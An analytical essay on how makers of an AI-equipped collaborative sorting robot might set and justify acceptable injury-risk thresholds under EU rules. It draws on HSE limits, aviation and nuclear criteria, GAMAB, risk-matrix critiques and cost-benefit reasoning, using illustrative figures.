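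The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards cited under the AI Act. If the Commission cites the new risk-management standard in 2027, the maker of the sorting cell could use it more than a year before the delegated requirements have to apply.

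The maker must first decide which parts of the cell are safety components. The vision component clearly is one, and EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety. The sorting classifier's status is less clear. Regulation 2026/1744 excludes AI used only for automation, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The classifier's errors can put the operator at risk, so the maker would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

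An AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires outside assessment. For machines, that requirement depends partly on whether the component's behaviour evolves through learning. Either way, a maker selling the cell in February 2027 will have to decide how much injury risk is acceptable, because neither the AI Act nor the draft risk-management standard will set a figure.

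### Reasons to leave the level open

The AI Act and prEN 18228 cover very different systems, and no single acceptable level of risk could suit them all. A surgical robot may injure patients far more often than a sorting robot injures operators and still be worth using, because the disease would do more harm. An exam-marking system may never injure anyone but could deny a student a place at university. These differences are a good reason not to put one number in a general law, but a weaker reason to leave the number out of a standard for one type of machine. ISO 10218 already sets a required reliability level for robots' safety functions, even though robots do many different jobs.

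Numerical requirements also become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the high-risk rules for AI in products will not apply until August 2028. By then, a required miss rate based on 2021 cameras would be seven years old. A limit on harm should last longer, because a broken finger is as bad in 2028 as it was in 2021. Better technology may justify a stricter limit, but standards bodies revise their documents regularly and could tighten it. The European standards bodies plan to start on the next version of their AI standards as soon as they publish the first.

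Legislators also lack data. Serious injuries are rare, cells differ, and even the pain limits for robot contact, which researchers can measure directly, remain in dispute. But the provider has even less data, since it sees mainly its own machines. The new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for monitoring systems in use and reporting serious incidents, which should give regulators broader data. Those data may still leave out many of the injuries that matter in a sorting cell, such as a bruised hand, because an incident involving a person's health counts as serious only if it results in death or serious harm.

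Fundamental rights are the strongest reason for leaving the acceptable level open. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) traces the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk to the kinds of harm involved, particularly harm to fundamental rights. Under the European draft's definition, an act can interfere with a right without causing any further damage. For example, reading a person's private data without consent interferes with the right to privacy even if nothing else happens.

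Suppose the factory used the cell's camera recordings to time the operator's breaks without permission. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the law permits the interference at all, so it would make little sense to set an acceptable number of such recordings per 100,000 hours. The draft calls some rights absolute, meaning that nobody may limit them under any circumstances, and any permitted rate above zero would contradict that definition. Teichmann similarly expects authorities to assess remaining bias partly by whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination.

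prEN 18228 also leaves the acceptable level open for hand injuries, even though they can be counted. A standard could set numerical limits for physical injuries and use legal tests for rights, so the difficulty of counting privacy violations does not explain why a robot standard has no injury limit.

### When providers set their own limits

Suppose two makers sell similar sorting cells. One sets its threshold at 1 injury per 100,000 hours of shared work, the other at 10. Each documents its criteria, consults operators and shows that its cells are exactly at its threshold. A factory with 50 cells, each in use for 4,000 hours a year, would have about 2 injuries a year with the first maker's cells and 20 with the second's. These figures are illustrative, but the published scope of prEN 18228 does not rule out such a difference. Both makers could call their residual risk acceptable, and an operator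 who knew only that could not tell which cells were safer.

Competition may favour the higher-risk cell. If the second maker uses its looser limit to run the arm faster, the factory sorts more objects per hour, while much of the extra risk falls on operators who did not choose the machine. The factory pays for some of the resulting injuries through sick leave and compensation, but a buyer can compare speed and price much more easily than injury rates.

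The provider also has a financial interest in where the limit is set. Suppose it plans to allow one injury per 100,000 hours, then finds that the finished cell's overall residual risk is 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. It can redesign the cell, which costs money, or raise the limit to two, which costs almost nothing. Better technology or new injury data may call for a stricter limit, so there are good reasons to allow changes. But a provider that loosens the limit after seeing the result is fitting the standard to the machine.

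Outside assessors can catch some of this by checking whether the maker fixed its criteria before testing and whether its evidence supports the claim. They would find it harder to reject a limit of ten as too high, because no law or standard gives a figure to compare it with. They would have to argue from the maker's reasons, from what other makers achieve, or from their own view of what society accepts, and the maker could dispute each one.

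## What must a threshold state before it can decide anything?

Makers will have to write their own thresholds, so they need to know what a usable one contains. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of an argument built on a threshold. An organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25 for an AI system it developed to analyse processes. Testing and field data give an estimated risk score of 0.18. This is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

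The comparison is correct, but the example doesn't specify what 0.18 measures. The sorting cell could have the same score, which is below 0.25 whatever it measures, and still fail its own illustrative threshold. If 0.18 is the probability that a full-time operator gets hurt in a working year of 2,000 hours, the cell injures people about 10 times per 100,000 hours, which is ten times that threshold. If 0.18 is the number of injuries per 100,000 hours, the cell is more than 50 times safer and passes easily. The score could also be an average of questionnaire answers, which isn't a rate at all.

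Lee and colleagues use this scenario only to illustrate statistical reasoning, and their paper also contains a much fuller pattern for threshold arguments. Its top claim is that a system meets its defined thresholds for deployment in a particular context. The developer breaks safety down into measurable quantities and combines them with a formula declared in advance. The developer must carry the uncertainty in each quantity through the calculation and check whether the quantities are correlated. The developer must also use policy or regulation to justify the thresholds and their order of priority if they conflict.

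An organisation that followed the pattern would have to supply most of what the scenario lacks. But the pattern also accepts thresholds for computing expenditure or autonomous capability, and a system can stay below a computing threshold and still injure many people.

Few published safety cases state even this much. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that acceptability criteria were underspecified. Many studies claimed that a system was "no worse than" some baseline without establishing whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

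### Eight adequacy criteria

An adequacy criterion is a condition that a threshold must meet for a pass to be informative. The table gives eight, each with a failing and a passing example from the sorting cell. The list starts from the gaps in the 0.25 scenario. No standard or paper contains all eight criteria, but each has support in at least one source discussed below. All figures are illustrative.

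| A threshold needs | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A named harm, the people exposed and a unit of exposure | "Risk score of at most 0.25" | At most 1 injury needing medical treatment per 100,000 hours of work at the cell, counting operators, cleaners and technicians |
| 2. Operating conditions and a system version | "In normal use" | Software version 4.2, belt at 0.1 metres per second, trained adults, bare hands or the orange gloves supplied |
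| 3. A level fixed before the result is known | The maker picks the limit after the trials | The maker gives this text to an outside assessor a month before the trials |
| 4. A reason for the level | "Approved by management" | Sorting by hand at this belt caused 1.2 such injuries per 100,000 hours, and the cell must do better |
| 5. A required confidence | "No injuries during the trials" | The evidence must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, otherwise the cell fails |
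| 6. A rule for adding up hazards | "Every hazard is below the limit" | The limit applies to the total from all hazards at the bench, including falling castings |
| 7. A consequence | "The maker will look into it" | The factory switches the cell off until new evidence meets the limit |
| 8. A rule for revision | "Reviewed as needed" | Review every year, after any treated injury and after any change to the conditions in item 2; a looser limit applies only to later trials |

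The last column, read from top to bottom, is a complete threshold for the cell. An assessor could use it to reject a machine, but could not do so with "0.25" alone.

### Harm, exposure and conditions

Thresholds in older industries limit the probability of a harm, or of an event very close to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) quote two examples in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems more often set limits on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safety measures harder to justify, because they are not tied to a concrete accident.

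The requirement in item 1 also appears in other work on those developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its limits for misuse on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare companies and audit them.

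A threshold must define the unit of exposure as carefully as the harm. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that the car industry's hazard analysis lets engineers rate exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by the share of operating time it takes up. Switching from one to the other can change the rating completely. In the sorting cell, an operator who reaches to the belt 60 times an hour, for one second each time, is exposed very often but for less than 2% of the time, so an engineer could get a lower rating by choosing the share of time.

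van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, add that an assessment has to consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are. A limit that counts only operators ignores the cleaner who reaches under the belt at the end of the shift.

Item 2 is needed because an average can hide a dangerous situation. The illustrative rate for the cell's moving arm, 0.6 injuries per 100,000 hours, could be the average of 0.1 for the 90% of hours worked with bare hands and 5.1 for the 10% worked with grey gloves. The cell would pass, even though an operator who always wears grey gloves would face five times the limit.

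Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, make this argument for automated driving, where they expect the industry to need separate acceptance criteria for different scenarios because road conditions vary so much. They also say that single measures, such as accidents over time, become less relevant as systems become more complex. Such measures then need support from other indicators that engineers can both predict during design and observe in operation. A sorting cell is far more controlled than a road, so one injury rate with narrow conditions may still work there. But if the factory can't control which gloves people wear, it needs a separate limit for each kind of glove.

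The threshold's conditions should include the software version for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues recommend that claims about context include a version, because every update to a model can change its risk. This is harder to apply to a classifier that learns during the shift, a problem that comes up again with retraining.

### Fixing the level

Ziosi and colleagues put criteria-setting before risk assessment. Some industries have long had this rule. NORSOK's *Risk and emergency preparedness analysis* (2001), a standard for Norway's oil and gas industry, lists establishing acceptance criteria "prior to execution of the risk analysis" among its main elements.

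The definitions of the harm and of the people exposed need to be fixed early, along with the number. Suppose that a casting breaks a technician's toe during the trials. The maker could keep its limit of one injury per 100,000 hours but decide afterwards that it covers only injuries from the arm, or only injuries to operators. Either change has the same effect as raising the limit. Lee and colleagues require a formula declared in advance, which only partly prevents such changes.

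A stated reason lets other people dispute the level. If the maker says only that management approved a limit of one, an operator who thinks it should be 0.5 has no reasoning to challenge. But when the limit is based on the record of sorting by hand, the operator can ask whether that record includes the years before the factory bought a slower belt. Lee and colleagues ask for this sort of justification, and van Lier and colleagues want one that the public can examine. Standards offer little help in finding one. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for systems that fall short without any part breaking, gives no guidance on setting quantitative acceptance criteria. The next section discusses which reasons are good ones.

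Item 5, the required confidence, prevents a machine from passing on too little evidence. Suppose a cell causes 10 injuries per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit. If a trial without injuries is enough to pass, this cell has about a 37% chance of passing a 10,000-hour trial, and a higher chance of passing a shorter one. The maker then benefits from collecting less evidence. Requiring a level of confidence gives the maker a reason to collect more, because a short trial can't provide that confidence. Burton and McDermid want the required confidence built into the target values themselves, and the pattern that Lee and colleagues propose also accounts for uncertainty.

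### Adding up, switching off and revising

The cell's three hazards each stay below the limit but together reach 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. Van Lier and colleagues warn that several minor risks can accumulate into a serious one. The rule for adding risks must state which ones to include. If the factory installs a second arm on the other side of the belt, each arm could pass on its own while the operator between them faces twice the risk, so a limit per person is safer here than a limit per machine.

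The rule must also deal with shared assumptions, which are one reason to check for correlations. The illustrative estimates for the moving arm (0.6) and trapped fingers (0.5) both depend on how often the operator reaches to the belt. If the operator reaches 90 times an hour instead of the assumed 60, both estimates rise by half and the cell's total goes from 1.5 to 2.05. Someone who treated the two errors as independent would be too sure of the total, because they would expect the errors to cancel out some of the time.

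As for the consequences of missing a threshold, *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) describes how industries treat acceptance criteria as absolute, meaning that a company that does not meet them must take measures. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal for automated vehicles that gives this responsibility to a regulator, who monitors the accident rate on the road and acts if it exceeds the target. The regulator works with the manufacturer if one manufacturer's vehicles cause the problem, but if all makes are equally affected, the technical rules are probably at fault.

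"Measures" can mean almost anything, though, including adding a warning sticker. When a residual-risk threshold is crossed, people have to stop using the system, and the text should name who switches it off. This may be the item that matters most to the operator of a factory that loses money every minute the belt is stopped.

Burton and McDermid also expect targets to change as use grows and as society's expectations shift. Growth matters even when the risk per hour stays the same. The illustrative limit allowed two injuries a year in the factory with 50 cells. With 5,000 cells it would allow 200 a year, and the public may view that total differently. Lee and colleagues ask that every safety case specify which updates require a fresh check.

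Items 3 and 8 are compatible, even though one fixes the level and the other lets it change, as long as a looser limit never applies to results the maker has already seen. If new injury data show that the old limit was too high, there is no reason to wait for the next trial to apply a stricter one.

### The list applied to a real case

Lee and colleagues also report a case with actual data, in which an Australian research team tested an AI system that replaces one of the two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts. Bids have no correct score, so the team measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. Across 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%. The team had set a threshold of 5% in advance and reports 95% confidence that the system was below it.

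That threshold does well on items 3 and 5. Item 1 is a problem because inconsistency is not a harm, and two reviewers can agree perfectly and still choose the wrong supplier. The unit is also unclear. The method defines the tested quantity as the difference between the two kinds of pair, which was minus 0.2 percentage points, but the result compares the AI pairs' own rate of 2.8% with the limit. The AI pairs could be inconsistent up to 5% of the time if the 5% limit applies to their rate, or up to 8% if it applies to the difference.

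The paper gives no reason for choosing 5%. Giving one would have exposed a conflict with its main claim, that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one, because a 5% limit would allow a process noticeably worse than the humans' 3.0%. The safety case relies almost entirely on the direct comparison between 2.8% and 3.0%, and very little on the threshold. The paper recommends continued monitoring but does not say what happens if inconsistency later rises above 5%.

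### Limited, justified and modifiable

van Lier and colleagues approach the problem from ethics. They write about robots that go on learning new skills after their designers have finished, and argue that nobody can align such robots fully with human values. Some incidents will therefore happen whatever the designers do. It doesn't follow that people should put up with them. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable only under three conditions: it is limited, it is justified, and its assessment stays modifiable.

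A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. Probability and severity matter, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. An irreversible catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely, but a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage. A risk must also be fair to be justified. Even a small risk may fall entirely on workers who had no say, and acceptance by a company or a market does not show that a technology's risks are ethically acceptable. The third condition covers changes that nobody foresaw, such as hotter summers that heat the equipment in a previously safe playground enough to burn children.

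Much of this matches the list. "Limited" covers the harm and people in item 1 and the adding-up in item 6. "Justified" corresponds to item 4 and "modifiable" to item 8. van Lier and colleagues also accept that the right response may be narrower operating conditions, stronger safeguards or not deploying the robot, which is close to item 7.

The cell's threshold counts "an injury needing medical treatment", so a cut with two stitches and a lost finger count as one injury each. Because losing a finger is permanent, the threshold needs a second, much lower limit for permanent injuries, such as 0.02 per 100,000 hours (again an illustrative figure).

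The three conditions require more justification than the list does. A maker could satisfy all eight items and still place the whole risk on temporary workers who can't refuse the job, or set a limit of 50 injuries per 100,000 hours for a bad reason. The list is only a test of whether a threshold can decide anything, so a threshold that passes may still lead to wrong decisions.

Items 3 and 5 have no clear counterpart among the three conditions. "Credible" limits presumably need good evidence, but van Lier and colleagues don't specify a required level of confidence or say that the threshold must be set before the result is known. Without those two items, a maker could call a risk limited and justified after seeing how large it was. "Modifiable" could even help the maker do this, by allowing changes to the assessment once the results are in.

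### Thresholds made of colours

Many organisations would write the sorting cell's threshold as a colour. A risk matrix is a grid with frequency along one side and severity along the other, and each square is green, yellow or red. According to an article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means it needs monitoring and, where possible, reduction, and red means it is unacceptable. The edge of the red area is a threshold, probably the kind engineers meet most often.

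In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that these grids can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high because an ounce is a negligible spill. Over a week, the first leak releases 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

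Risk matrices can even do worse than chance. For example, a matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and mark a hazard yellow when either score exceeds 0.5. A hazard that scores 0.45 on both stays green, although its risk (frequency times severity) is about 0.20. A hazard with a frequency of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 turns yellow, although its risk is only 0.09. Such errors become common when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe. A random ranking is then better than the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. A robot cell may well fit this pattern, with many bruises and very few amputations.

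Cox also found that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. If one band runs from 1 to 10 injuries per 100,000 hours, the two makers who chose 1 and 10 as the limits for their sorting cells would get the same colour. Most of the papers examined in the JPT article contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red squares less risky than some yellow ones.

This is an objection only to thresholds that consist of a colour or a score, which item 1 already rules out. A limit in injuries per 100,000 hours doesn't depend on where someone drew the edge of a band. Krisper wants to abandon matrices and estimate risks as ranges and probability distributions.

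Defenders of the matrix have a fair point about early design work, when nobody has injury data and a precise rate would be a guess. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu credit matrices with helping people discuss which risks are high and which are low. That may be enough to decide which of the cell's hazards to study first, but not whether the cell may run. Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can give misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda, as a maker with a machine to sell would be.

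Some of Cox's criticism still applies to a limit on injuries. Someone has to judge whether a bruised hand "needed medical treatment", and a factory nurse may disagree with a hospital doctor. The European draft standard on AI risk management lets providers grade severity in words, so the problem will persist. A short definition helps, for example "any injury for which a doctor or nurse did more than clean and cover a wound".

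### Aiming at the number

Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, raise the more basic objection that fixed criteria encourage people to meet a number when they should be looking for ways to reduce the risk. Companies on the Norwegian continental shelf had by then used upper limits on acceptable risk for more than 20 years, and most people thought a risk analysis made no sense without them. Aven and Vinnem proposed dropping these limits entirely and letting cost-effectiveness, in a wide sense, guide decisions.

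This could easily happen in the sorting cell. The overall risk is 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours and the limit is 1. The maker fits a better camera, which lowers the risk to 0.95, and nobody looks for further reductions because the cell has passed. A €50 tray under the end of the belt would catch falling castings and remove another 0.3. Over a working life of 50,000 hours, at the earlier value of €20,000 per injury, the tray would save €3,000 (all figures illustrative).

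Limits can also distort the analysis. An engineer whose estimate comes out at 1.05 times the limit will go back over the assumptions and probably find one that was too cautious, but is much less likely to reopen an estimate of 0.95. Even if every correction is honest, the remaining errors will mostly be underestimates of the risk.

Both complaints are right about how people behave, and the second is a reason to fix the calculation method in advance, along with the level. But a cost-effectiveness test can't replace the limit because, as the camera example showed, it takes no account of how high the risk already is.

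Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, still requires operators to set acceptance criteria in the areas they are responsible for. *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry* (2018), which the regulator published under its former name, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, addresses some of Aven and Vinnem's concerns. It tells companies to take ownership of residual risk and to be more cautious when uncertainty is high, and it describes ambitious targets as a driver of safety work. It also acknowledges that an assessment may sometimes show that the risk is too great for an activity to go ahead.

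HSE's framework also combines a limit with a duty to keep reducing risk. The sorting cell's safety case therefore needs to claim both that the overall residual risk is below the threshold and that the maker has looked for further measures and left out none that was worth its cost. Leaving out the €50 tray would defeat the second claim, even if the risk were well below the threshold.

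## What justifies one level of risk over another, and who may accept it?

An operator could fairly ask why the sorting cell's illustrative threshold is one injury per 100,000 hours rather than ten, or a tenth. HSE sorts the criteria regulators use to answer such questions into three kinds. Under an equity criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which usually leads to a limit on the risk to any one person. Under a utility criterion, regulators compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. Under a technology criterion, they treat a risk as low enough once its owner uses state-of-the-art controls.

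HSE finds fault with individual-risk limits, cost comparisons and technology rules when regulators use any one of them alone. Limits on individual risk often lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Cost comparisons put no upper bound on risk. A strict technology rule would make a furniture workshop keep its floor as clean as a medicines factory's. HSE's framework therefore combines all three.

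### Britain's limits on the risk of death

HSE sets the upper limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. For members of the public, on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for either group. For comparison, the background risk of death from all causes is about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

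The limits grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the safety authorities publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded in February 1988 with a document that compared nuclear risks with others people already lived with. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, the framework drew on actual industrial data. HSE adds that the limits came from the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements. So 1 in 1,000 is roughly the level of risk that the most dangerous work could achieve at the time, which is a practical reason for the number but not much of a moral one.

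The limit is also very lenient. In 1999/2000, the risk of death was 1 in 21,438 per year in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. A building firm with twenty times the construction death rate would still have been within the limit. HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite" and calls them guidelines, yet companies often treat them as targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice.

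HSE replies that most of the protection comes from the duty to make even risks below the limit as low as reasonably practicable. That duty goes back to a 1949 court case about a mining death, Edwards v National Coal Board. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for British pipeline operators, quotes the court's principle that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

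No court has said at what ratio a measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public they used 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a measure isn't worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the factor. But HSE does not let a company rely on this calculation alone or use it to avoid established good practice. Aven, in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, goes further and lists it as a myth that cost-benefit analysis can verify that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

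The "grossly disproportionate" test is itself unsettled. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, notes that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The government plans to define the term in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. A maker that relies on a factor of 3 today may therefore need a different one in a few years.

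### Why nuclear power and aviation have fixed numbers

For radiation workers, regulators could convert a limit on the risk of death into a limit on dose, which a badge can measure. *Concepts of Risk*, from King's College London, explains that data published in 1977 implied that a dose of 50 millisieverts would eventually kill about one person in 1,600. This was below the accepted limit of 1 in 1,000, so British regulations of 1985 made 50 millisieverts the annual maximum. Scientists later reassessed the evidence. Hansard (2002) records that from January 2000 the maximum was 20 millisieverts for workers, and that it fell from 5 to 1 for the public. The University of Glasgow calculates that a worker who received 20 millisieverts every year would face an average risk of death of 1 in 1,300 per year. Although the permitted dose had fallen, the limit on the risk of death was still 1 in 1,000.

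Operators of complex nuclear plants cannot directly measure the risk of accidents that have not happened, so they combine the failure rates of components, safety systems and people into an estimate for the whole plant. In its 2026 draft, ONR compares such estimates with two upper levels: a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year that accidents kill a given individual, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills 100 people or more. These levels have no legal status. An old plant that exceeds one may keep running if its operator has a plan to reduce the risk and shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term.

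Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. AMC 25.1309, the official guidance to the European certification rules, sets out how the limit was derived. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The rule-makers reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. They then divided by a hundred, on the assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, a figure the guidance describes as arbitrary.

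Both industries could do this because they had long records of investigated accidents or exposures, and because reactors and airliners resemble one another closely enough for the records to be useful. Each also has an authority that can refuse a licence. Much less evidence is available for sorting cells, because they differ in tools, tasks and people, and many minor hand injuries never reach a national register. The pain limits for robot contact are the nearest equivalent of a dose limit, since they connect a measurable force to a harm. But while HSE chose a level of risk for deaths, nobody has chosen the level of hand-injury risk that such limits should achieve.

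### At least as good as before

French transport rules instead require a new rail or guided transport system to offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. Engineers call this GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*. Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk Assessment 4. Risk acceptance criteria* that the owner of Norway's railway infrastructure applied a similar principle to changes in its system.

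The rule can be applied without putting a price on injury or deciding how much risk people should bear. It also tends to become stricter over time, because each safer system becomes the standard for the next. But it needs an equivalent system to compare with, and the old system may itself be too dangerous. Haugen and Rausand point out that because the rule compares risk "globally", it ignores how risk is distributed, so a new system can pass by making most people safer and a few people less safe. If the sorting cell spares ten packers from strained backs but crushes the fingers of the one remaining operator, total risk may well fall. A separate limit on each person's risk would prevent this but would make the rule more complicated.

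Automated driving has a similar rule, with human drivers as the baseline. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that authorities should license automated driving systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. This is stricter than GAMAB, which allows equal harm.

The weak point of comparing a machine with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a machine could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. It could also cause new kinds of crash that a human would easily avoid. Defenders can answer that the average reflects what people actually face on the road, and that more people would die while we waited for a machine as good as the best driver. That answer is stronger for roads, where the machine would often replace a drunk driver,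 than for a factory, where the employer can already send a drunk operator home.

### Minimum endogenous mortality

German transport engineers have used a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, which says that a new transport system must not significantly raise the risk of death from what Haugen and Rausand call "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries, this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 in 10,000 per year, and the rule uses that figure as its baseline. It sets the maximum increase at 1 in 100,000 per year.

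The rule is attractive because it protects everyone to a level based on the safest group, without needing a comparable older system or a price on life. But the choice of a 5% increase is no more scientific than HSE's choice of 1 in 1,000. The allowance also applies to each system separately, so a child exposed to twenty new systems that each use their full allowance would face twice the original risk. This matters less if few people use twenty risky new systems at once, which was probably true of railways but is less obviously true of machines with learned components.

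The rule is also a poor fit for work. A child on a train has hardly chosen the risk and earns nothing from it, whereas an adult operator gets wages and training. HSE's limit for workers is a hundred times the German allowance, but we can't determine from either number whether these differences justify that much more risk.

### Costs, benefits and whose money it is

Cost-benefit analysis uses no fixed level of risk, but it requires a monetary value for each harm. For deaths, analysts use the value of preventing a fatality, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk rather than the worth of anyone's life. In 2001, HSE used about £1 million. Haugen and Rausand give common values between $1 million and $15 million, a range wide enough to reverse many decisions.

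The best argument for the method is that money spent on one hazard can't be spent on another. A factory that pays €9,000 for a camera may then go without a hoist that would have prevented more injuries. In presentation slides, Kohler accordingly treats acceptance as a decision between possible actions and gives absolute limits only a minor role, to check whether an activity is feasible.

The result depends on whose costs count. Haugen and Rausand contrast society's view with a company's, which leaves out costs covered by insurance and tax relief. They observe that few or no measures look worthwhile from the company's view. In the sorting cell, the second camera would prevent €3,000 worth of injuries. If insurance and public health care cover three-quarters of that, the factory saves only €750 (illustrative), although the injury to the operator's finger is the same.

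The cost of the camera is also certain, while its benefit is statistical. At 0.15 prevented injuries per cell, about six cells in seven would have had no such injury even without the camera. A manager looking back after ten years will usually see a wasted €9,000, which helps explain why someone outside the company needs to insist on this method.

### What people already accept, and what they say they accept

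Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, proposed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society's behaviour already reveals its preferences about risk. He compared the deaths and benefits of activities such as skiing, flying and electric power. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from imposed ones. On this view, a regulator can find an acceptable level of risk for a new technology by looking at the risks of old ones.

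But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people find existing risks acceptable by asking 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought many of the risks were too high, so accident statistics did not show what they found acceptable. They did agree with Starr that voluntary and more beneficial activities may carry more risk.

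When people are asked directly, their answers depend on the wording of the question, and they can easily demand more safety when someone else will pay for it. A small group in one American town also can't represent the workers at a factory in Bolzano. Surveys can still help set a threshold by showing which injuries operators fear most. A limit on permanent injuries could be easier to derive from such answers than from a table of compensation payments.

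Starr's factor of 1,000 applies to the sorting cell only if the operator's work is voluntary. An operator who could take an equally good job tomorrow accepts the risk somewhat as a skier does, but one who would lose their house by quitting does not.

### Three answers for one cell

The cell's overall residual risk is 1.5 injuries needing treatment per 100,000 hours, and hand sorting at the same belt caused 1.2. Two of the grounds limit deaths, so they require a conversion. Suppose that one operator works at the cell for 2,000 hours a year and that one treated injury in 1,000 is fatal. The German allowance of 1 death in 100,000 per year then becomes

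0.00001 deaths per year ÷ 2,000 hours per year × 1,000 injuries per death = 0.000005 injuries per hour

or 0.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. The same calculation with HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 gives 50. All figures for the cell are illustrative.

| Ground | Highest rate allowed, per 100,000 hours | Cell at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers | 50 | May run, if the risk is also as low as reasonably practicable |
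| At least as good as hand sorting | 1.2 | May not run |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 0.5 | May not run |

HSE's limit has no practical effect here, but the duty to keep reducing risk below it does. The maker clearly has to add the €50 tray for falling castings. The second camera costs exactly three times what it saves, so by the nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb the maker has to fit that too. The tray and the camera each reduce the risk by 0.3, which brings the cell down to 0.9. It would then pass the comparison with hand sorting but still fail the German rule.

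The conversion depends heavily on the assumed share of treated injuries that are fatal. If only one in 10,000 were fatal, the German allowance would rise from 0.5 to 5 and the original cell would pass easily. Nobody is likely to know that share for a new kind of machine, so a limit on deaths is a poor basis for a threshold on hand injuries, even if it suits reactors. The comparison with hand sorting doesn't need this guess because it uses the same injury on both sides, which is a good reason to prefer it for this cell.

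### Compared with whose work?

"Existing system" could mean several things at the belt. Suppose, again for illustration, that a person sorting alone suffers 1.2 injuries per 100,000 hours, two people sorting side by side suffer 1.6 each, and a conventional robot behind a fence causes 0.2, mostly when someone goes in to clear a jam. At 1.5, the collaborative cell is safer than two people sorting side by side, more dangerous than one person sorting alone, and far more dangerous than the fenced robot. A maker who can choose the comparison after seeing these figures can therefore determine whether the cell is judged safe enough.

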